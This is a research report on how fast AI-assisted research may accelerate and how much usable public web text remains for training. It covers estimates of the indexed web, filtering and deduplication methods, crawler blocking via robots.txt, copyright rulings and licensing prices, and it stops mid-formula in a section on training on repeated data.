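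A week later Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It also admitted that it had previously noticed large increases in the speed of its own research only after they happened, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). On November 10 Anthropic said it had reached the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

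Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. The day before, it had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". So the announcement is mainly a forecast. IT之家 points out that a company selling shares has reason to make its technology sound powerful, but such a company also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors.

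### What people would still have to do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, the share of human-only tasks shrinks, but those that remain limit the overall speedup. If people still had to do 10% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could speed up at most tenfold. The model leaves out compute bottlenecks, which would lower that limit.

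Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when to give up on an approach. The best researchers are valuable now because of this same judgment. If AI took over the rest of the work, the argument that scarce talent limits progress could become stronger for a while, because a much larger research effort would depend on an even smaller group of people.

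AI may acquire that judgment too. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's choice was better than the person's. It favored the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement over five months is stronger evidence than either score that AI may acquire this judgment.

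The capacity to check AI's work may run short before research taste does. Claude can already write code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic expects human review to slow development if reviewers can't keep pace. Automated review helps, but Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

Some of this scarcity would be deliberate. Anthropic told investors that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control. Under such a rule, a lab would need people who understand the research well enough to supervise it. Researchers have gained that understanding by writing code and running experiments themselves, but they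 are now handing that work over to AI.

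## How much high-quality public text exists and when it would run out

The claim that the stock of good public text is nearly fixed relies mostly on one calculation, which Villalobos and colleagues published in its current form in 2024. They estimated how much text the public web contains, subtracted the text too poor to train on, and allowed for some repetition in training. Then they estimated when training datasets would grow as large as this adjusted total.

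### Counting the web

The calculation covers the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, but it reports roughly how many results each search has. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, then the index contains about 250 billion pages, assuming the sample resembles the index. Villalobos and colleagues repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

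They took the amount of text per page from Common Crawl, a free archive that has been copying web pages for nearly two decades. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text (one byte stores one English letter), and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So the stock is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave each quantity a range instead of a single value and simulated many combinations. Some of the ranges extend further up than down, which probably explains most of the difference. The 95% range for the total is 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens.

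Common Crawl offers a partial check. It has copied pages from about 75 billion different web addresses, which the same arithmetic converts to 130 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts everything Common Crawl collected before 2023 at 240 trillion tokens. But the archive often copies the same page several times, so the two figures agree if roughly half of the 240 trillion tokens are duplicates.

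The number of pages is much less certain than the amount of text on each. Google's search API reports about twice as many results as its search page for the same words, and Villalobos and colleagues used the higher counts. They also accept that Google's index may differ from the whole indexed web by a factor of two to five. English accounts for about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, but only 20% of the web according to one survey. If the survey is right, Common Crawl covers other languages poorly, and the true total could be 2.25 times as large.

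How fast the stock grows is also unclear. By the same word-counting method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep writing. Old pages disappear (studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year), and Google may drop the least useful pages to make room for new ones.

*No, AI hasn't run out of data*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for sharing private data, objects to counting only public text. OpenMined estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, which totals more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). But bytes are a poor measure of what a language model can learn, since a four-gigabyte film takes up as much space as the text of more than half a million web pages. Most of the remaining data is also private, which is a separate problem from how much text the public web contains.

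### Allowing for quality and repetition

Much of the web is advertising, error messages, or lists of product codes. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They based this partly on an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who used ordinary filters to cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size and then ranked what was left. The best model came from training on only the top half, which was 10% of the original sample.

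Villalobos and colleagues also assumed that training for several epochs makes a dataset worth three to five times its size. Taking a middle value for each range gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

In their summary of the study, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text, which adjusts for quality and repetition, at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Later in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that filtering would shrink the stock fivefold and repetition would increase it fivefold, so its estimate remained about 500 trillion tokens.

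Only about 100 trillion of the 400 trillion tokens in the effective stock are unique. The rest account for the value of training on the same text more than once. A lab would therefore run out of unused high-quality text long before it used up the effective stock.

### When datasets would reach the limit

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If the largest dataset keeps growing by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach the limit is

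years = log(stock / current dataset) / log(yearly growth factor)

Villalobos and colleagues based their growth factor of 2.4 per year on about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to match a stock of 400 trillion in about 3.75 years (log(400 / 15) / log(2.4)), in early 2028. It would match the 100 trillion unique tokens in 2.2 years, in the middle of 2026.

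The second projection is based on growth in training compute. By the square-root formula, 400 trillion tokens is the compute-optimal amount of text for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate, labs would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, so this projection also gives 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median date for a training run that uses the whole effective stock is 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI, assuming 500 trillion tokens and compute that grows fourfold a year, put the limit at about 2029.

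The forecast is not very sensitive to the size of the stock. If there were three times as much text, datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach the limit 15 months later (log(3) / log(2.4) = 1.25 years). Using the lower of Google's two page counts would make the date less than ten months earlier. If the stock grew by 7% a year, the date would be about four months later.

The growth rate of datasets matters at least as much. The 95% range for the 2.4-fold estimate is about 1.9 to 3.0. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put growth at 2.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI gives 3.7-fold on its dataset sizes page. The table shows when the largest dataset would reach the limit under several combinations, starting from 15 trillion tokens in April 2024.

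| Stock | 1.9-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 | 2025 |
| 400 trillion tokens | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 1,200 trillion tokens | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

Overtraining brings these dates forward. A model trained on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. If text use grows 2.4-fold a year, that brings the date forward by 11 months. Villalobos and colleagues modelled how much a profit-seeking developer would overtrain, assuming that customers use a model more when it is better or cheaper. Depending on how strongly customers respond, the best choice ranged from almost no overtraining to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. The latter requires ten times as much text and would have exhausted the stock in 2025.

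Epoch AI noted that mixture-of-experts models could also exhaust the stock at a tenth of the compute or less if they need 20 tokens for every parameter, including those that are inactive for a given token. It left this out of its forecast because the scaling laws for such models were poorly understood.

Dataset growth could also slow. Epoch AI expects labs to put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which needs far less human writing than pretraining. If datasets had grown only 1.5-fold a year from April 2024, a stock of 400 trillion tokens would have lasted about eight years. The forecast therefore describes what happens if labs keep enlarging their datasets as they did until 2024, but they have less reason to do so as good text gets harder to find.

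### Why the 2022 forecast was earlier

The first version of the study gave much earlier dates. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected low-quality text to last until 2032 if datasets kept growing at the historical rate, or until 2040 if growth followed the available compute. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%.

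The 2022 version assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated writing, such as books and scientific papers. Curated writing is scarce, so the estimated stock was only about 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues later raised the estimate because of two findings. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which increased the estimate fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

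Together these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion (50 trillion × 2) and 250 trillion (50 trillion × 5). Some of the remaining gap to 300 trillion may be because the 2022 version counted only English. The new stock is 30 times the old one, and datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year take 3.9 years to grow 30-fold. This accounts for almost all of the shift in the projected run-out date from 2024 to 2028.

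The 2022 version of the forecast was right about demand. Llama 3's dataset passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the year high-quality text was forecast to run out. But the forecast defined high-quality text too narrowly, and labs got past the supposed limit by making better use of ordinary web pages. The current estimate could be too low for the same reason.

Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* repeats its estimate that the stock is 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes new work from April to November 2026 on chips, data centres and computing capacity, but no new estimate of the stock of text.

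### What counts as high quality

Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset higher quality than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model, a working definition they call fairly vague. Style and accuracy are not part of the definition, so a badly written forum post is better data than an elegant essay if it improves the model more.

Text quality depends on what the developer wants the model to do, since a model that is better at one task may be worse at another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this. The team took example questions from standard tests, looked for web pages on similar subjects, and trained a small program to find more pages like them. Models trained on the selected pages matched models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset, with less than half the compute, and matched models trained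 on unfiltered text with about a fifth. But models trained on pages chosen to resemble the grading tests were worse at other tasks.

The stock of text that teaches a particular skill can be far smaller than the general stock. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. If Common Crawl has 130 trillion unique tokens, it contains fewer than 650 billion tokens of mathematics before any filtering for quality.

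The definition also compares datasets of similar size, but developers usually have to choose between datasets of different sizes. Keeping the best 30% of the web instead of the best 2% produces a dataset that is worse on average but fifteen times as large. Which one produces the better model depends on how much text the developer can process.

### How developers filter the web

The usual procedure starts with raw web pages, which contain menus, advertisements and computer code as well as writing. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a typical version. The developers used the program Trafilatura to extract the main text from Common Crawl pages collected up to October 2025. They blocked known malicious sites, kept only English and Chinese pages, and removed duplicates. Two specially trained language models then graded the remaining pages,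 and only those graded as high quality went into the dataset.

The first step, extracting text from web pages, can itself change the size of the dataset a lot. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that stripping out the formatting left about 100 billion tokens per crawl (one of Common Crawl's periodic passes over the web), while the extraction program Trafilatura left 45 billion. Much of the difference was probably menus and other repeated text, but extraction programs also discard useful writing. *AICC* (2025) compared Trafilatura with a language model trained to read web pages, using the same pages and identical filters for both. The language model produced 372 billion tokens of usable text, 17% more than Trafilatura's 317 billion.

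Simple rules then remove most of the rest. Mohri and colleagues measured how much of a Common Crawl sample survived different filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| All of these and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb rules, plus deduplication and a quality score (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

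If applied to all 240 trillion tokens, the RefinedWeb rules would leave about 31 trillion and the DCLM-Baseline procedure about 5 trillion, or 2.1%. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40% would remain, but their range applies to text in all languages with duplicates already removed. Adjusting for both differences raises the DCLM-Baseline share to around 9%, just below their range.

DCLM-Baseline's quality score comes from a small program trained to recognize text that resembles a set of good examples. The examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and a collection of instructions and responses for training chatbots. DCLM's developers chose these examples by trying several candidates and testing the resulting models.

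Quality classifiers can badly misjudge unfamiliar text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia's classifiers gave high scores to advertisements and everyday conversations that the company had translated into English. Filtering the text again with a language model removed about 10.6% of the tokens, and models trained on the cleaned version did slightly better.

### Finding duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. A program calculates a short code, or hash, from the text of each page and deletes all but one of the pages with the same hash. Near-copies, such as the same news story on two sites with different headlines, have different hashes and require another method.

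The usual one is MinHash. The program lists every short run of words on a page, converts each run into a number with a fixed scrambling rule, and records only the smallest. For any two pages, the chance that their smallest numbers match equals the share of word runs they have in common:

chance of a match = word runs on both pages / word runs on either page

If two pages have 100 different runs between them and share 80, the chance that their numbers match is 80%. Repeating this with many scrambling rules gives each page a short list of numbers, and the proportion that match shows how similar two pages are. The program then groups pages whose lists partly match and compares only those, because comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long.

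Deduplication saves compute, but *Olmo 3* (2025) cites evidence that pages with more copies tend to be better, perhaps because people repost what they find useful. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents and removed pages that broke their filtering rules and exact copies, then near-copies and text that recurs across pages, such as headers and footers. They could then choose to repeat the best documents, so how often the model saw a document no longer depended on how often it had been copied online.

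Removing every duplicate can make a dataset worse. Common Crawl visits many good pages repeatedly, so a developer who deletes every page that appears in another crawl may be left mainly with pages that appeared once, many of which are noise. For this reason, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* removed duplicates only within each crawl, which still eliminated 40% of the pages. The resulting token counts are larger than full deduplication would give, but they include the same text several times.

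### What open datasets contain

Frontier labs seldom say much about their training data, so published datasets are the best evidence of what filtering produces. The sizes below come mainly from *Essential-Web v1.0*, *AICC*, *K2-V2* (2025) and Mohri and colleagues.

| Dataset of web text | Year | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 160 billion |
| RefinedWeb, public part | 2023 | 600 billion |
| RedPajama-V2 | 2023 | 30 trillion |
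| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| TxT360, Common Crawl part | 2024 | about 4.4 trillion |
| Essential-Web | 2025 | 24 trillion |
| AICC | 2025 | 7.3 trillion |

These datasets overlap heavily because they all come from Common Crawl, so adding their sizes would count the same pages many times. Most of the variation in size comes from how strictly their makers filtered and whether they removed duplicates across crawls.

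Collections limited to openly licensed or public-domain text are smaller. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists earlier collections of 228 billion and 1.2 trillion tokens. Common Corpus itself has about 2 trillion, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token.

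Books add little to the supply of public text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) presents 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, digitized through Google Books. They contain 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Four more collections of this size, with no books in common, would add only about a trillion tokens.

The web datasets also allow a rough check on the estimate of 100 trillion unique good tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of English. If English is 45% of Common Crawl, and the indexed web is four times as large as Common Crawl, FineWeb's methods would produce about 130 trillion tokens from the whole indexed web. However, FineWeb was deduplicated only within each crawl. The Common Crawl part of TxT360 was deduplicated across all 99 crawls it uses, and the same calculation gives only about 39 trillion tokens.

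The estimate of 100 trillion lies between these two results. If repeating the text in training is as useful as having about four times as much of it, the effective stock is between roughly 155 and 530 trillion tokens, and datasets growing 2.4-fold a year would reach it between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2028. This assumes that text outside Common Crawl is as good as the text inside it, and that filters for other languages work as well as those for English. It also assumes that a lab can collect the whole indexed web. Google has an index of it, but other labs would need to crawl the three quarters that Common Crawl lacks.

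### How strict a filter should be

A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web and should choose the best part. With more compute, a developer soon uses up that part and must either repeat it or add lower-quality text. Repeated text gradually becomes less useful, so adding new, lower-quality text is eventually the better choice. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) made this argument for models trained on images and captions, and criticized setting a filter without considering how much compute the training run will use.

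*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same pattern in language models, even without repeating data. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP. The trend, fitted to models trained with at most 10²² FLOP, extrapolates to a best share of 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) looked for this trend and didn't find it. The team varied model size, training length and filter strength. After accounting for random variation between runs, they found no clear relationship between the best filter strength and compute. They suspect the results disagree because the other study relied on extrapolation. The two teams also ranked pages differently, one by their similarity to test questions and the other by their similarity to a set of good documents.

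Mohri and colleagues went furthest and asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, using the filters in the table above. Then they trained models of different sizes on each version, for as many epochs as kept helping or as their budget allowed. They judged the models by their loss on three collections of cleaner text, so that learning to predict junk wouldn't improve a model's score.

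At low compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst. With enough training, though, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of ever overtaking most of the filtered versions. Small models apparently waste much of their limited capacity on junk, while larger ones can learn to distinguish it from useful text.

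The team then deliberately added junk to the training data. Pages of random letters did little harm to large models. Pages with their words in random order helped a model with 330 million parameters after enough training, probably because the model could still learn which words tend to occur together.

Even the loosest filter, which kept half the sample, lost to the unfiltered version. The result therefore doesn't depend only on the strictest filter, which left about 14 million tokens, too few to learn much from however good the text is. Mohri and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison between RefinedWeb's rules and no filter on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

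They predict from these runs that training on all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl could beat training on the RefinedWeb version once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take nearly five years at the recent growth rate. It is also 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect the effective stock to run out. The prediction is very uncertain because the full archive is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample in the experiments.

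If filters should loosen as compute grows, the stock of good text is less fixed than the data argument assumes. Labs would respond to a shortage by accepting text they now throw away, so the quality of what they added would decline gradually, with no particular date when good text ran out. The estimate of the effective stock keeps about a fifth of web text, so removing every filter could increase it at most fivefold. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone the limit by 22 months, or by less if models learn less per token from the extra text than from the text labs already use.

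## Which text developers are allowed to use

The estimates of when text will run out are based on the indexed web, but developers can use only part of it. Some pages are behind paywalls or on servers that block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. Other text is easy to download but unlawful to copy, such as a pirated novel on a file-sharing site. Crawlers can't reach printed books, but a US judge has ruled that a company may buy them, scan them and train a model on them.

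### Robots.txt

Website owners give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a public file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. Googlebot collects pages for Google, GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl. An owner can allow Googlebot and refuse GPTBot and CCBot.

The robots.txt convention dates from the 1990s and works only if crawlers obey it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) note in *Consent in Crisis* that all major search engines respect robots.txt, although it is not legally enforceable. Publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring it. Some of these disputes may come from the difference between collecting training data and opening a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI uses GPTBot for the first and ChatGPT-User for the second, so a site that blocks only GPTBot is still open to ChatGPT-User.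 *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied with the type of bot.

Owners also make mistakes because they have to know the name of every crawler they want to refuse. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize as its own but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot. A newer addition to robots.txt, the Content-Signal line, lets owners state which uses they accept (search, AI answers or training) without naming companies, but crawler operators can still ignore it.

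### Blocking and charging crawlers

Network providers can enforce a site's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare delivers web pages for nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, and can stop a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In 2025 the company announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare will block AI web crawlers by default*.

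Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) divides AI traffic into search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents acting for a user. Since September 15, 2026, sites that join Cloudflare have by default blocked training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. A crawler with several purposes gets the strictest setting that applies to any of them. Googlebot is one such crawler, so a site that blocks training may also disappear from Google's search results. Many owners will probably allow training to keep their search traffic.

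Owners can also charge crawlers for access through Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the code 402 ("Payment Required"). The crawler's operator can pay or do without the page.

If web pages were sold at a low price, a frontier lab could still afford enough of them to train a model, but a university could not. An average page has about 1,750 tokens, so a lab that kept 13% of what it collected would need about 66 billion pages to fill a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's. At a hypothetical price of one cent per page, they would cost $660 million. By comparison, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in a single quarter.

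### How much of the web is closed to crawlers

Longpre and colleagues studied about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to the public training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three datasets. The team used an internet archive to trace each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its site completely barred the crawlers of at least one of seven organizations.

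| Share of tokens restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

This definition overstates what any single developer lost. Sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources. The share was 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta.

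Terms of service restricted far more text, between 45% and 55% of all tokens. Most crawlers ignore these terms, although a site may be able to sue over them. The estimates are rough, with a margin of error of ±30 percentage points for RefinedWeb.

More recently, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites completely blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, while 9.5% blocked CCBot and 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot. Some of these sites block crawlers in general, since 4.0% blocked even Googlebot. Blocking was again concentrated among the biggest sites, with 25.2% of the thousand most popular blocking GPTBot. These figures are for sites rather than tokens, so they can't confirm Longpre and colleagues' forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4% of all tokens by April 2025.

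### Training on a book and pirating it

Most text that a crawler can reach is under copyright. US law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. A transformative use, which serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this test to language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered training separately from how Anthropic had obtained its books. He held that companies can train on books they have bought legally, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a central library, which he ruled was not fair use.

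In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, largely because the authors had offered little evidence of harm. He suggested that other authors might win by showing that AI-written books flood the market and reduce sales of their own books, a theory called market dilution. The law professor Matthew Sag objects that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition as such, and he notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide the case.

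Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), filed on July 20, covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each. Their authors and publishers gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying. They can still sue over what Claude writes, or over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025, so the settlement is not a licence for future training. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several law firms and one class member have appealed, which could delay payment, and that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

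If the average book has 100,000 words, the settlement covers about 60 billion tokens at roughly 2.5 cents each, equal in size to 0.4% of Llama 3's training data. Buying all 482,460 books at $20 each would have cost Anthropic far less, under $10 million. Under Alsup's reasoning, the ban on piracy makes books more expensive to obtain, but a company that can buy and scan them loses access to few of them.

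### The cases of 2026

The first ruling on AI training by a US appeals court went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. On September 29, 2026, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

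The Ross system only found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing itself, so the ruling doesn't settle the question for language models, though its reasoning may still affect them. Ross could have written its training questions from ten million free court opinions, but using headnotes was quicker. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying", but necessity can be.

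Frontier labs can make a better case that they need the text. In a dispute with music publishers, Anthropic argued that building a general-purpose model required essentially all publicly available text, and that it had collected song lyrics only as a by-product (PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026)). If judges accept this argument, the need for enormous amounts of text will help developers justify copying it without permission.

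The most closely watched case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild. The companies argue that models learn from works and don't reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. In September, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI and told Stein that requiring paid licences would put American AI companies at a disadvantage, according to Albanese (2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

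The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If most are articles of about 1,000 words, they contain some 14 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training data. OpenAI could easily do without them, but the reasoning behind a ruling against the company would probably apply to most of the web. Other owners are suing before this case is decided. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

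### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, companies may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For text on the web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable, and robots.txt is one common way to make it. A robots.txt file can therefore have legal force in the EU, although US law treats it as a request.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it did the training. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American government's position. A fair-use victory in New York would not necessarily free OpenAI from European opt-outs. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its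 models had memorized German song lyrics, and that the mining exception did not cover this memorization.

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that copyright holders could opt out of, but many artists and publishers opposed the proposal. Developers can avoid the British rule by training elsewhere. In a November 2025 case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

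### What licences buy

Rights holders want developers to pay for text. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in a brief to Judge Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist and that unpaid training harms them. Press reports give the terms of several deals:

| Deal | Reported terms |
|---|---|
| Google and Reddit, 2024 | about $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | more than $250 million over five years |
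| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years |
| Amazon and The New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

News archives are small compared with pretraining datasets. A newspaper that published 200 articles of 800 words every day for 50 years would have an archive of about 3.7 billion tokens. A thousand such archives with no text in common would be only a quarter the size of Llama 3's dataset.

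Reddit is much larger, with about 16 billion comments at the end of 2023. At a guess of 50 tokens each, they total 800 billion tokens, about 5% of Llama 3's dataset. On that guess, Google pays about $75 a year per million tokens. HarperCollins' price is $40,000 per million tokens for three years, nearly 180 times Reddit's price for the same period. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.1 billion a year at Reddit's price, which a frontier lab could afford, and $600 billion for three years at HarperCollins'.

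Sag thinks the greater obstacle is the number of owners. A lab can negotiate with Reddit, but the trillions of tokens in a large training run come from far too many people for it to negotiate with each one. He says licensing can handle millions of rights, as it does in music, but doubts that it can handle billions. Pay Per Crawl might avoid part of this problem because it needs no negotiation, but the payment goes to the website, which often doesn't own what its users have written.

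### How much text these limits remove

Blocking has so far removed little of the total stock of text. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 7% of the stock makes text run out one month sooner. Obeying every site's terms of service would remove roughly half the stock, which would make text run out less than ten months sooner. Common Crawl and the labs also have copies of many pages made before the restrictions, so new blocks mainly affect recent writing.

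The effect on quality is greater because the sites that block crawlers are disproportionately news sites, forums and social media. A crawler that obeys robots.txt ends up with a larger share of online shops and organizations' home pages. Unreliable sites may also be easier to crawl. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found no valid robots.txt file on about a quarter of 672 working misinformation sites, while nearly all of C4's largest sources have one.

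It is less clear how much this harms models. News made up nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, but Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations concerned news. News articles may still teach a model facts and clear writing that help with other requests. The damage is probably worst for recent events and specialist subjects, where few other pages contain the same information.

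If courts broadly rejected fair use, the main problem for American developers would be the quantity of text. They would depend on text that is licensed, openly licensed or in the public domain. The largest open collections have about 2 trillion tokens each, compared with perhaps 100 trillion good unique tokens on the whole web. By the 20-to-1 rule, 2 trillion tokens would support a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a four-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Neither of the 2025 rulings on language models went that far, and the Ross decision concerned a direct competitor, so a broad rejection looks unlikely but possible.

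## Training on the same text many times

A lab that runs short of usable text can repeat what it has, but the data argument assumes that this soon stops helping. Researchers measure the benefit as effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have improved the model as much as the repeated text did. If two passes over 10 billion tokens lead to the same loss as one pass over 19 billion fresh tokens, the dataset's effective size is 19 billion tokens.

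### What each extra pass is worth

Most early large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested that advice with more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. They assumed that text loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time a model goes through it again, which leads to the formula

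effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

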